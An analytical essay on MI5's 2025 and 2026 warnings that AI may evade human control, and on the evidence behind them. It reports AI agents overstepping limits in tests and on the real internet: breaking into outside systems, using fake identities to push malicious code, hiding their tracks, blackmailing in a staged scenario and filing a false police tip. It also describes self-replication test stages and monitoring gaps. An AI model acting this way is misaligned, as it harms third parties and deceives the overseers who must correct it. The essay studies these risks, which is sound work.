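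An AI system that shut down part of the electricity grid would endanger national security in the ordinary sense, even though the threat came from a new source. Parliament would not need to extend MI5's functions to cover it, as it did for serious crime in the *Security Service Act 1996*. Helping the police to catch drug dealers was a different job from protecting national security. MI5 would have no role if an AI system merely embarrassed its maker.

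MI5 might be involved long before anyone settled the legal question. McCallum said in the speech that after an appalling violent crime, it can be hard to tell at first whether the attacker was a terrorist, was working for a foreign state or had a personal grievance. The same would be true of a computer attack. If hospital systems across London failed, investigators would have to consider Russia and criminal gangs, and they might take weeks to conclude that nobody had ordered the attack.

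The law therefore probably permits what McCallum described, which was only study. The law would matter much more if MI5 wanted a warrant to search a developer's computers. But it doesn't explain the timing of the warning, since the relevant words were the same in 2024, when he said nothing about the risk. He might also have mentioned the 1989 Act if he had thought of the work mainly as a legal duty, but the only Act he cited in the speech was the National Security Act 2023, in connection with hostile states.

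### An AI agent as an insider

MI5's long experience of people who pretend to be loyal is a more distinctive qualification than its legal mandate. *Intelligence, Security and the Law*, an MI5 lecture from the years after the Cold War, described the service's job as identifying and investigating threats. The hardest to identify are often insiders, people who use their authorised access to an organisation to harm it.

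An AI agent can be in a similar position. A company that uses one to maintain its software gives it passwords, access to files and permission to make changes. If the agent begins to work against the company's interests, it doesn't need to break in.

The AI Security Institute expected to build tests of whether an AI system could plant weaknesses in its developer's code, without human monitors noticing, to make the model's weights easier to steal. A foreign spy working as an engineer at the developer might do the same thing, so the Institute's plans come close to treating AI like such a spy.

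McCallum did not make the comparison himself, but he introduced autonomous AI immediately after the "human – sometimes inhuman – adversaries" that MI5 had spent a century outwitting. He also used the word "evade", which people often use of fugitives. These hints are slight, so using the comparison to explain the speech is mostly guesswork.

Still, the comparison helps show what MI5 could contribute. A spy takes care to behave well when colleagues are watching, so good behaviour under observation is poor evidence of loyalty. It may be poor evidence about an AI system too. Some precautions work on both because they don't depend on knowing what the insider wants. An employer can limit what a worker or an AI agent can access, keep records that neither can alter, and require another person to approve dangerous changes, such as deleting the company's backups.

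An AI system is less like a human insider when it comes to motive. Someone investigating a human insider can look for debts, resentment or political conviction. The Bulgarians who worked for Russia wanted money and the thrill of playing spies. An AI system has no debts, and it might do harm simply because its developers gave it a badly chosen objective. An investigator would learn more from its training records than from anything like a background check.

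Another difference is recruitment. When Russia recruits strangers online, MI5 can try to trace the people giving the orders. An AI system that goes wrong because of its training has no recruiter to trace. The comparison with a human recruit would be almost exact if a foreign intelligence service secretly altered a model during training so that it would work for them later, but then a person would again be behind the harm, and MI5 would be doing its traditional work.

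Unlike people, AI models can be copied. A company can run thousands of copies of one model, and a fault in one is likely to be in all of them. Removing one copy would be like dismissing one employee from an office where everyone had the same secret loyalty. But copying would also help investigators. They could leave a confidential file unlocked, see what a copy of the model did with it, then repeat the trap a thousand times with copies that remembered nothing, which MI5 can't do with a suspect. The method works only if the model can't tell the trap from ordinary work.

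MI5 could not arrest an AI system either. In his speech, McCallum warned people who might take Russian money that they were disposable, might never be paid and would not be included in a prisoner exchange. Such a threat may deter someone who needs cash, but it has no obvious effect on software. The nearest equivalent to an arrest is to shut the system down and delete all its copies, which requires finding them first.

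MI5's experience is therefore most relevant to protecting an organisation from an AI system that is still inside it, and less relevant to working out why the system misbehaved or dealing with copies that have escaped. McCallum's speech does not offer AI developers advice on loss of control from the National Protective Security Authority, which already advises businesses about theft and sabotage. He might have made such an offer if he had raised the subject mainly because of MI5's skill with insiders.

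### Institutional interest

The least flattering explanation is that MI5 benefits when people are afraid. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the socialist daily *Morning Star*, made a general version of this argument after McCallum's speech that year. It urges readers to be "doubly suspicious" when unelected officials such as generals and spies make politically charged speeches. It argues that people tend to treat these speeches as neutral, though they would see the same words from a politician as partisan.

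The newspaper objected to McCallum's claims about Russia and Iran, and said the evidence for them was, "of course, too sensitive to share". As its main precedent, it cited MI6's false intelligence about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. It suspected that McCallum was preparing the public for war, or helping the government blame foreigners for riots at home. The editorial did not mention AI, which was only a small part of the speech, but its argument would apply to any warning from a secret agency.

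The suspicion is reasonable as a starting point. Whether it explains the AI passage depends on what MI5 could have hoped to gain.

A bid for more funding is the most obvious possible motive, but McCallum's 2025 speech gives little support for it. In October 2024, a few weeks before the government's budget, he had said that allocating MI5's "finite capacity" was harder than he could remember in his career, as Semafor reported. A year later, he didn't mention resources in the passage on AI, and other parts of the speech made a stronger case for funding. A minister deciding whether to give MI5 more money would probably be more swayed by twenty potentially lethal Iranian plots than by a risk that "may" exist in the future.

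In 2025 MI5 was so busy with hostile states that it had just reduced some of its counter-terrorism work. A second version, that it needed a new enemy to stay relevant, therefore makes little sense, though it might have been plausible soon after the Cold War.

Recruitment is more plausible as a minor benefit. McCallum said in 2021 that he wanted his speeches to attract applicants, and a mathematician choosing between MI5 and an AI company might like to hear that the service is working on the same problems. But he made no appeal to such people in the passage.

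McCallum may also have been preparing the public for a new unit. *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reported the launch of the AI Threat Assessment Centre a year later. MI5's internal papers could show whether planning for the centre began before October 2025, but they are secret. Even early planning would be a reason to distrust the warning only if MI5 had exaggerated the risk to justify the centre.

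The best reply to the charge of self-interest is that McCallum asks for nothing in the passage. He could still have a subtler self-interested motive, because a hedged warning protects the person who gives it. If an AI system did serious harm in 2028, he could point out that he had raised the possibility, and if nothing happened, nobody could say he had been wrong. Officials have good reason to want that protection, but the wording would equally suit someone who was honestly uncertain, so the speech does not show which motive he had.

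The *Morning Star*'s complaint about secret evidence is weaker for AI than it was for Russia and Iran. Outsiders cannot easily check how many plots MI5 has tracked, so they have to decide whether to believe MI5. But McCallum claimed no secret knowledge about autonomous AI in the 2025 passage. Companies and the AI Security Institute also publish many of their tests of what AI systems can do, so readers who distrust MI5 can judge the risk without relying on its word.

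## What evidence is there that AI systems can evade human control?

When McCallum gave his warning in October 2025, nearly all the public evidence came from tests in which researchers had set up the situation. In 2026, AI agents overstepped their limits on the real internet several times, and in some cases nobody noticed for days or months. None of these agents appears to have kept going once people tried to stop it.

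### What was public when he spoke

The most authoritative source was the *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, which the countries at the Bletchley summit had commissioned. The House of Lords Library quotes its finding that some AI systems had "begun to display rudimentary versions of some oversight undermining capabilities". Experts still agreed that no existing system could undermine human control.

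An AI system that could hide a copy of itself would be hard to switch off. In April 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of whether systems can copy themselves. The tests cover four stages: getting hold of the model's weights, getting computing power, moving onto it, and staying there. Tasks include buying time on a cloud company's machines and passing the identity checks that financial companies run on new customers.

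AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows how success rates changed on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. AISI published these figures in December 2025, so McCallum's audience could not have known them, but MI5 may have, since AISI shares its results with the government.

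The figures are less alarming than they sound, because the tasks are simpler than what a system would have to do in reality. The best models were good at getting money and computing power but struggled to move onto other machines and stay there. To escape, a system would also have to succeed at every stage in turn. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴), even if nobody was looking for it.

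As AISI pointed out, a perfect score would not show that a model would try to copy itself without being told to. In December 2025 it had no evidence that any model had done so. It had also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found no signs that models were deliberately underperforming, although a few models detected that they were being tested and acted differently.

The best-known evidence about what models would try to do came from *Agentic Misalignment*, a June 2025 study by Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models. Researchers gave AI models harmless business goals in a fictional company and put them under pressure. In one scenario, a model learned from an email that an employee who might obstruct it was having an affair, and it threatened to expose him. Models also leaked sensitive information and disobeyed direct commands.

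*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the models the company had in use in summer 2025 and put the risk that misaligned actions by them would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic was judging its own products, though it also published a review by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI. The report came out twelve days after McCallum's speech, and its conclusion is quite close to his.

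### Were the tests contrived?

Three months before the speech, some of AISI's own researchers argued against this kind of evidence in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025). They compared research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach sign language to apes.

A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and once signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Many people took this as evidence that she could invent phrases, but nobody had counted how often such combinations would turn up by chance. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee, Nim, did with its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the right signs without realising it, and funding for the research collapsed.

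Summerfield and colleagues thought AI researchers were making similar mistakes. Many relied on striking anecdotes, ran no proper control conditions and had no clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also wrote about models as if the models had beliefs and desires. According to the blackmail study's published materials, the scenario ruled out other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The result is therefore weak evidence of what the model would do if it had other options.

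Summerfield and colleagues made a similar point about a test in which models received an instruction to shut down while solving maths problems, and some overwrote the shutdown command. They compared this sort of test to telling a model to recommend one dessert while also informing it that another was better. If it wavered between the two, nobody would think it a threat to humanity. The comparison works less well here than in cases where the instructions conflict, because some models overwrote the command even when explicitly told not to.

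The authors accepted some of the evidence. They agreed, for example, that OpenAI's o3 model had often tried to cheat at chess, attempting to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games. They wanted better research because they took the possibility of catastrophe seriously.

Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the paper, but the obvious one is that these were stress tests, designed to find out what can go wrong rather than how often it does. Researchers who had caught a model lying about insider trading in an invented firm made this kind of defence in advance. They called their result an "existence proof" that the behaviour was possible, and said they were not estimating how often it would occur. Such a result is enough to support McCallum's word "may", though it would not have supported "probably will".

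According to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*, the company traced the blackmail in the tests to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and said that newer models no longer behaved this way. Researchers at Anthropic reported only "substantial progress", and their follow-up work described other failures, including an agent that altered records and one that hid a change to computer code.

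Anthropic's explanation partly supports the critics. Summerfield and colleagues had compared a model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly without being one, and a model that repeats science fiction plots fits that description. But an agent playing a gangster with access to a company's real email account could still do damage. McCallum's argument didn't depend on whether AI "means" any harm, so this objection doesn't weaken it much.

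### Agents on the real internet in 2026

In the summer of 2026 the evidence changed, because agents that were supposed to be taking tests reached computers belonging to other people.

OpenAI disclosed the first case in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an agent had left its test environment for the open internet and, over five days, broken into several outside computers and then into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It was apparently looking for the answers to its test. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a letter from the chair of a Commons committee to the AI minister, refers to several agents that had been communicating with one another.

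Anthropic found similar cases when it searched its own records. In three of them, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cyber security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, so they had some reason to treat the targets as imaginary, and the people who set up the tests were at least partly to blame.

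Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, from January, which the company did not discover until August. The company then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. This result is hard to interpret because many of the records presumably came from systems with no way to reach the internet, and the first scan picked out only 9.2 million for a closer look. Claude reviewed those, so the company relied on its own model to assess its models' conduct.

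The best-documented case is in AISI's *Incident Report* from August 2026, which describes a cyber security challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters to see how much the models could do.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to put malicious code into free software that the public uses. It researched the volunteers who maintained the software and used several invented identities to press one of them to accept the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer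 refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

According to AISI, the agent acted this way because it was trying to finish its task. Nobody had told it to deceive people, and it had no apparent goal beyond solving the challenge. AISI could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with the real world, and described its evidence on this as mixed.

The case does not settle the argument over contrived tests, because some of the same criticisms apply to it. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the challenge by permitted means, much as the blackmail scenario had left its model without a better option. However, AISI also saw the behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly, so the faulty instructions do not fully explain it. The institute had accidentally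 run something like the comparison that Summerfield and colleagues had asked for.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, or about 21%, but this is not a reliable rate because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI also said that most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity by one agent. It did not know how likely such behaviour would be in other conditions.

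According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected that the incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' new products. It is reasonable to ask this about a company that announces its own model's misbehavior, but a stunt is much less plausible for AISI, which sells no models and had to admit that its own monitoring was inadequate. GitHub, the website that hosted the software, also confirmed that the agents had broken its rules.

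On 4 August, ten months after McCallum's speech, Ollie Whitehouse of the NCSC spoke of "human-like deceptive behaviour" in a general statement about such incidents, the UK Defence Journal reported. The NCSC was by then discussing a present risk. Whitehouse said that finding out after the event would not be enough, and that people needed to oversee such systems in real time and plan how to respond to unexpected events.

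### Smaller oversteps, and what OpenAI told MPs

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic described a different sort of behaviour, which it considered much less severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action by Claude:

- running commands on somebody else's server
- submitting sensitive forms on real websites
- reaching data that was supposed to require a fee or an access token
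- getting round limits on the tool it used to fetch web pages

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local governments. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

One of the forms was for information about a killing. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the model Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area". It had seen nobody, and it left the name and contact fields blank, so the police had no one to contact.

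Anthropic judged that the actions had minimal real-world effect, but they still matter as evidence because they were more ordinary than the break-ins. Some happened during the company's internal use of Claude, so overstepping is not limited to artificial security tests with the filters switched off. A human employee who sent a false tip to the police, or read data without paying for it, would be in trouble, but nobody would say the employer had lost control of its workforce.

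Four days later, on 13 October, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned AI companies in Parliament. McCallum gave his next threat update the same day. The committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists Aengus Lynch, first author of *Agentic Misalignment*, as a witness in the opening session. OpenAI's only listed witness, in the next session, was Tom Duff Gordon, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

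Constantin (2026) reported in *MI5 opens an AI threat centre* that OpenAI told the MPs "I cannot assure the committee" about rogue AI, and said that more incidents might come to light. One of the world's leading developers therefore would not promise MPs that it had found everything its agents had done. This was not an admission that OpenAI knew of other cases. A careful witness would avoid a guarantee that a later discovery could disprove, and Anthropic's belated fourth case shows why.

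In *Guardrails for growth*, published in November 2026, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wrote that AI agents had "broken out of test environments, accessed government systems, and bypassed safeguards". The list is fair, but it groups very different incidents. OpenAI's agent broke out of its test environment, whereas AISI's agents did not, because they already had permission to use the internet. The published examples of agents that "accessed government systems" include filling in a form on a public website, although the phrase sounds like espionage.

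### Which parts of McCallum's sentence does the evidence support?

McCallum warned of "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this description than for others.

The word "autonomous" is the easiest part of McCallum's warning to support, and it already was in 2025. According to AISI, the best models almost never completed software tasks that would take a person an hour in late 2023, but succeeded more than 40% of the time by mid-2025. In 2026, agents pursued break-ins and deceptions over several days without anyone approving the steps.

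The evidence on "oversight" is also strong. AISI's agents acted against real people between 25 and 28 July before anyone noticed, and general security monitoring caught the activity because AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran. OpenAI's agent went unnoticed for five days, and Anthropic took about seven months to find its January case. These cases reflect failures by the people in charge as much as the systems' capabilities, but McCallum's warning covers both. The problem may also be getting worse. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that frontier models were becoming harder to oversee.

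The agents clearly evaded human control in the sense of getting past a limit, but there is little evidence that they tried to get away from the people in charge. AISI's agent tidied up its earlier activity to hide from the software's maintainers and the public. It did not try to attack AISI or break out of the sealed environment that separated it from AISI's other systems. OpenAI's agent did leave its test environment, but apparently to find the answers. In both cases, people lost track of an agent that was pursuing its assigned task too single-mindedly.

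The evidence is weakest for a lasting loss of control. Once AISI's staff saw the alert, they shut down every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Anthropic was able to pause some of its training and testing while it made changes, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company checked recent tests run inside its own sealed environments and found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach unauthorized outside systems.

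In a lasting loss of control, people would know that a system was doing harm but be unable to stop it, or a copy of it would survive somewhere they could not find. An agent that oversteps a limit for three days but stops when someone ends the run does not meet either condition, however badly it behaved.

The line between the two is not always sharp, though, because ending a run does not undo what the agent has already done. One of AISI's agents left behind accounts that later agents could still use, and AISI had to work with GitHub to clean up what remained. AISI also thought that in several cases the agent had come close to succeeding, and that an alert person, rather than any technical barrier, had stopped it. If the maintainer had accepted the malicious code, it could have reached other people's computers, and switching off the agent would not have removed it.

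The hardest question to answer from the published evidence is whether a current model could survive on machines its developer doesn't control. In 2025, models scored lowest on this part of RepliBench. The models of late 2026 are far more capable, so those scores are poor evidence of what they could do.

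## What did MI5 do after the warning?

On 13 October 2026, almost a year after the warning, McCallum announced that MI5 had a new unit, the AI Threat Assessment Centre (AITAC), to assess dangers from AI for the whole of government. He also gave a stronger warning about the risk from AI itself than he had in 2025. MI5 has disclosed much less about what it did in the months between.

### Between the two speeches

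MI5's public announcements from that winter and spring, listed in its *News and Speeches*, give few clues. In December 2025, McCallum responded to the final Kenova report, which dealt with an agent inside the IRA. In March 2026, he made a statement about a tribunal case brought by a woman known as Beth, and MI5 reported that an exhibition it had helped to curate was up for a museum award. None of these announcements concerns AI, but MI5 rarely announces its research, so this is weak evidence that it was doing nothing. The Lords debate in January revealed nothing about MI5's work either.

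The best evidence of MI5's activity after the warning is in McCallum's October 2026 speech. In 2025 he had said that would-be terrorists "try to harness" AI. In the 2026 speech, Constantin reported, he said that MI5 had "caught terrorists seeking to exploit AI" to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. Officers had evidently come across AI in real investigations, but McCallum did not say how many. He also did not say whether AI had helped the suspects much, and a chatbot may tell a suspect nothing about a building's entrances that he couldn't learn by looking at them.

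That work was on misuse, and the only sign of activity on loss of control is AITAC itself. Planning for AITAC probably began well before October 2026, because it takes time to agree who will fund a centre with staff from several organisations, who will run it and who may see which secrets. Planning may have begun before that summer's incidents with AI agents, or the incidents may have prompted it.

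### The threat update of October 2026

McCallum spent only a paragraph or two on AI near the end of his 2025 speech. In 2026 he also discussed AI when describing several other threats, and Reuters listed it with Russia and Iran among the main threats.

McCallum said AI was "supercharging the cybersecurity contest between attackers and defenders". Several reports repeated the word "supercharging". In CNN's headline, AI was supercharging "rising threats", but McCallum's phrase covered defenders as well as attackers. An AI system that finds a flaw in a hospital's software could help a criminal break in or help an engineer fix the flaw first. The outcome depends largely on who finds it first and how quickly the hospital installs the repair.

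He also said that AI could produce propaganda tailored to each recipient, and that AI-enabled drones added "a new twist" to terrorism.

McCallum's greatest concern about misuse was biological weapons. He feared that AI could "change the stakes" on existing weapons or help terrorists create new pathogens (CNA, *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*, 2026). Nobody had yet used AI this way, so he was again describing a future danger, but this time one posed by terrorists.

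Filippa Lentzos of King's College London told the *Guardian*, in remarks Constantin quoted, that well-resourced groups and states were the more immediate concern. She said AI "amplifies expertise that is already there" and does not remove the need for it. A chatbot can supply only information. Anyone who wants to make such a weapon still needs practical skill, materials, equipment and a way to deliver it.

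This is consistent with McCallum's view, because he was ranking misuses by how much they worried him, not by how soon they might happen. But if Lentzos is right, MI5 should treat a lone extremist with a laptop as a less urgent problem than a hostile state's laboratory or a group that has already recruited a trained biologist. The remaining obstacles also help investigators, because buying equipment or approaching a specialist leaves traces that a private conversation with an AI model might not.

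McCallum then discussed AI as "a risk in itself", as Reuters summarised it. He named the alignment problem and said that humans had "no experience of facing an actor which is smarter than we are" and "capable of out-thinking us" in their history. He said MI5 was giving the issue serious attention.

Bioweapons were McCallum's gravest concern about the misuse of AI, but he did not rank loss of control against bioweapons or any other risk.

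### How the wording changed

The table compares the main points with MI5's text of the 2025 speech.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the danger is | "Non-human, autonomous AI systems" | "An actor which is smarter than we are" |
| What it might do | "May evade human oversight and control" | It is "capable of out-thinking us" |
| Where the harm comes from | AI may never "mean" us harm, but could still cause it | The alignment problem |
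| When | "Potential future risks" | No date; nothing like it in human history so far |
| Caution about hype | A warning against scaremongering; no Hollywood forecasts | A centre to "separate the bluster from the realities" |
| What MI5 is doing | Scoping out the risk | Giving it serious attention; opening AITAC |

The biggest change is from "systems" to "an actor". Security officials use "actor" for a party that acts on its own account, as in "state actor". The government's 2023 definition of a threat required "an actor with intent". McCallum now called AI an actor, or at least a possible one. He still did not say it had intent, and by naming the alignment problem he pointed to a fault in how people build AI systems rather than to malice.

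McCallum had also added a reference to AI's intelligence to the warning. The peers who debated the 2025 version in January had interpreted it as being about superintelligence, and his wording nine months later was much closer to theirs.

He reasoned that an officer who catches spies has to guess what the other side will do and prepare for it. An opponent that could reliably predict the officer's moves would defeat the usual methods, and MI5 has no earlier case from which to learn what to do instead.

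The agent that tried to slip malicious code into public software that summer failed because a volunteer was alert. A more capable agent might not have made the volunteer suspicious.

However, a system can be smarter than people and still be under their control. Chess programs have beaten the best human players for decades, and anyone can switch one off. Control also depends largely on what a system can access and whether somebody is watching it. The agents that overstepped their limits in 2026 did not need to be smarter than people to go unnoticed, mainly because monitoring was poor. Those incidents fit McCallum's 2025 statement about evading oversight better than his new one.

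The lack of precedent also does not make a bad outcome likely, since every new technology is unprecedented in some respect. It is still a good reason to distrust confident predictions, including reassuring ones.

McCallum's 2026 sentence about a smarter actor drops the words "may" and "potential", which he had used as hedges in 2025. He did say that people had no experience of facing such an actor, which implies that they were not facing one yet, but a hurried listener could take "is smarter than we are" as a description of the AI systems of 2026. The 2026 remarks also include nothing like his Hollywood disclaimer or his description of himself as a "tech optimist".

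McCallum remained cautious about hype. In 2025 he had promised to choose his words carefully, and in 2026 he gave a unit the job of telling "bluster" from reality. He again gave no probability for the risk, and nothing in these remarks would let anyone check in five years whether he had been right.

### The AI Threat Assessment Centre

AITAC is part of MI5 but serves the whole of government. According to Constantin, it draws on experts from the AI Security Institute, the NCSC and the National Crime Agency.

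McCallum did not mention the National Crime Agency in his 2025 warning, and the agency's work on fraud and organised crime is almost entirely about misuse.

AITAC is modelled on the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre (JTAC), which dates from 2003. JTAC brings together analysts from the intelligence agencies, the police and government departments in one team. It assesses what terrorists can do and want to do, so that ministers, police chiefs and officials at the Department for Transport, for example, all work from the same judgement. It does not run agents or arrest anyone. MI5 has since added a similar centre for state threats, and AITAC is the third. That puts AI beside MI5's two largest missions on the organisation chart, though the chart doesn't show how many people work at each centre.

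McCallum said AITAC would produce "all-source assessments", which are judgements that draw on every kind of information available, including secret agents, intercepted messages, foreign partners and published papers. This breadth matters more for AI than for most subjects because the relevant knowledge is so scattered.

Suppose an AI agent appears to have attacked the computers of several British water companies. The NCSC could examine the intrusions, and the AI Security Institute could judge whether any existing model was able to carry them out without help. The National Crime Agency might know of a gang that rents out such an agent, and MI5 might have an informant who says a foreign state is behind it. Or none of them might find a culprit, because the agent belongs to a company that has lost track of it. Each organisation would have part of the evidence, and a minister who received a separate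 paper from each might reasonably draw a different conclusion from every one.

When reporters asked how the centre would work, McCallum said it would give the government "a single version of the truth", Constantin wrote, citing Politico Europe. Otherwise, departments might put forward competing views. This is a real possibility in Britain because the department responsible for the AI Security Institute also promotes the AI industry, while the Home Office is mainly concerned with security. An official in either department could find an expert to support its existing policy.

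If everyone relies on a single version and the analysts are wrong, everyone will be wrong together. The best-known British example is the intelligence on Iraq's weapons before the 2003 war. The risk is greater for loss of control than for terrorism, because experts disagree about whether loss of control is likely at all. A good assessment would report that disagreement and give a low confidence rating where the evidence was thin, rather than hide the disagreement to give ministers a clear answer.

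AITAC could also estimate the likelihood of a serious loss of control, which McCallum did not do in either speech. If it follows the common standards for British intelligence analysts, it will at some point have to tell ministers whether such a loss by a given date is "unlikely" or a "realistic possibility", though the public may never see its assessment.

JTAC publishes one product, the national terrorism threat level, which runs from low to critical. An equivalent for AI would be hard to design because a single level would have to combine a terrorist's interest in bioweapons with the chance that a company loses control of a model. The public could do little about either, so it would make more sense to publish separate warnings for the people who can act on them, such as hospital network managers or AI company staff.

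### What MI5 has not disclosed

The government has not made public how many people work at AITAC or what it costs, so the announcement alone doesn't show how much MI5 has committed. AITAC could be anything from five analysts producing a newsletter to a serious capability with two hundred.

Staff are scarce, and McCallum said in the same speech that MI5's state threat caseload had quadrupled in a decade. Borrowing experts from other organisations reduces the burden on MI5 but leaves the AI Security Institute with fewer people to test models.

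The public also does not know how AITAC divides its time between misuse and loss of control, which matters most for judging what became of the 2025 warning. Several signs suggest that misuse gets more of that time. McCallum's examples of harm already under way were all about people, the National Crime Agency deals with criminals, and MI5 can do more about a suspect than about a badly trained model. However, McCallum also named the alignment problem and said it was getting serious attention, and the AI Security Institute's staff bring experience of testing for loss of control.

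The two subjects will compete for attention. A plot with a date nearly always seems more urgent than a risk without one, and counter-terrorism analysts are used to working on the most pressing lead first. If AITAC has no staff whose main job is loss of control, the subject could easily get only the time left over. MI5 could settle this by briefly stating how it organises the work, which would be of little use to an enemy.

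### Responses to the 2026 speech

McCallum's remark about an actor smarter than people got more prominence than the 2025 warning had. Constantin opened with it and linked it to the evidence OpenAI gave MPs the same day. Other coverage usually put misuse first. Khanna reported the launch of AITAC alongside terrorists' use of AI, and CNA led with bioweapons.

Farah Pandith, an expert on extremism, discussed the speech for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. She thought AITAC made sense as a response to fast-changing threats. She gave the example of a video with an AI-generated newsreader in a helmet and combat fatigues, which Islamic State supporters made after the 2024 attack on a Russian concert hall. She said any militant group with internet access could now do something similar.

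Pandith approved of McCallum's emphasis on resilience, including resilience to AI, and wanted AI companies to be part of the response. But her comments on the AI threat were entirely about its power "in the hands of bad actors", not the risk from AI itself. She mainly criticised McCallum for understating the role of social media recommendation algorithms in drawing young people into extremism. These algorithms are much older and simpler than the systems he was worried about, and they are already affecting teenagers.

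Adler (2026), a writer who had worked alongside MI5 on and off for twenty years, was more hostile. His article for the online magazine UnHerd, *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, compared the speech to a spy film script, a comparison McCallum had gone out of his way to avoid a year earlier. The AI dangers Adler picked out were all forms of misuse: terrorists' reconnaissance, drones and bioweapons. His summary of the speech did not mention an actor that could out-think people, although this would have suited his film comparison better than anything he did mention.

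Adler also argued that one of MI5's main aims is to survive in a "cutthroat public spending environment". This argument is stronger for the 2026 speech than for the 2025 warning, because MI5 now has an AI unit to pay for. The unit could still be useful, however, and if MI5 was as unprepared as Adler's headline suggests, it would presumably need better assessments.

In a speech at the Doha Forum on 5 December 2026, MI6 chief Metreweli joined McCallum in talking about the loss of control of AI. She called the danger "real" and urged developers to open their laboratories to testing, ABC News reported.
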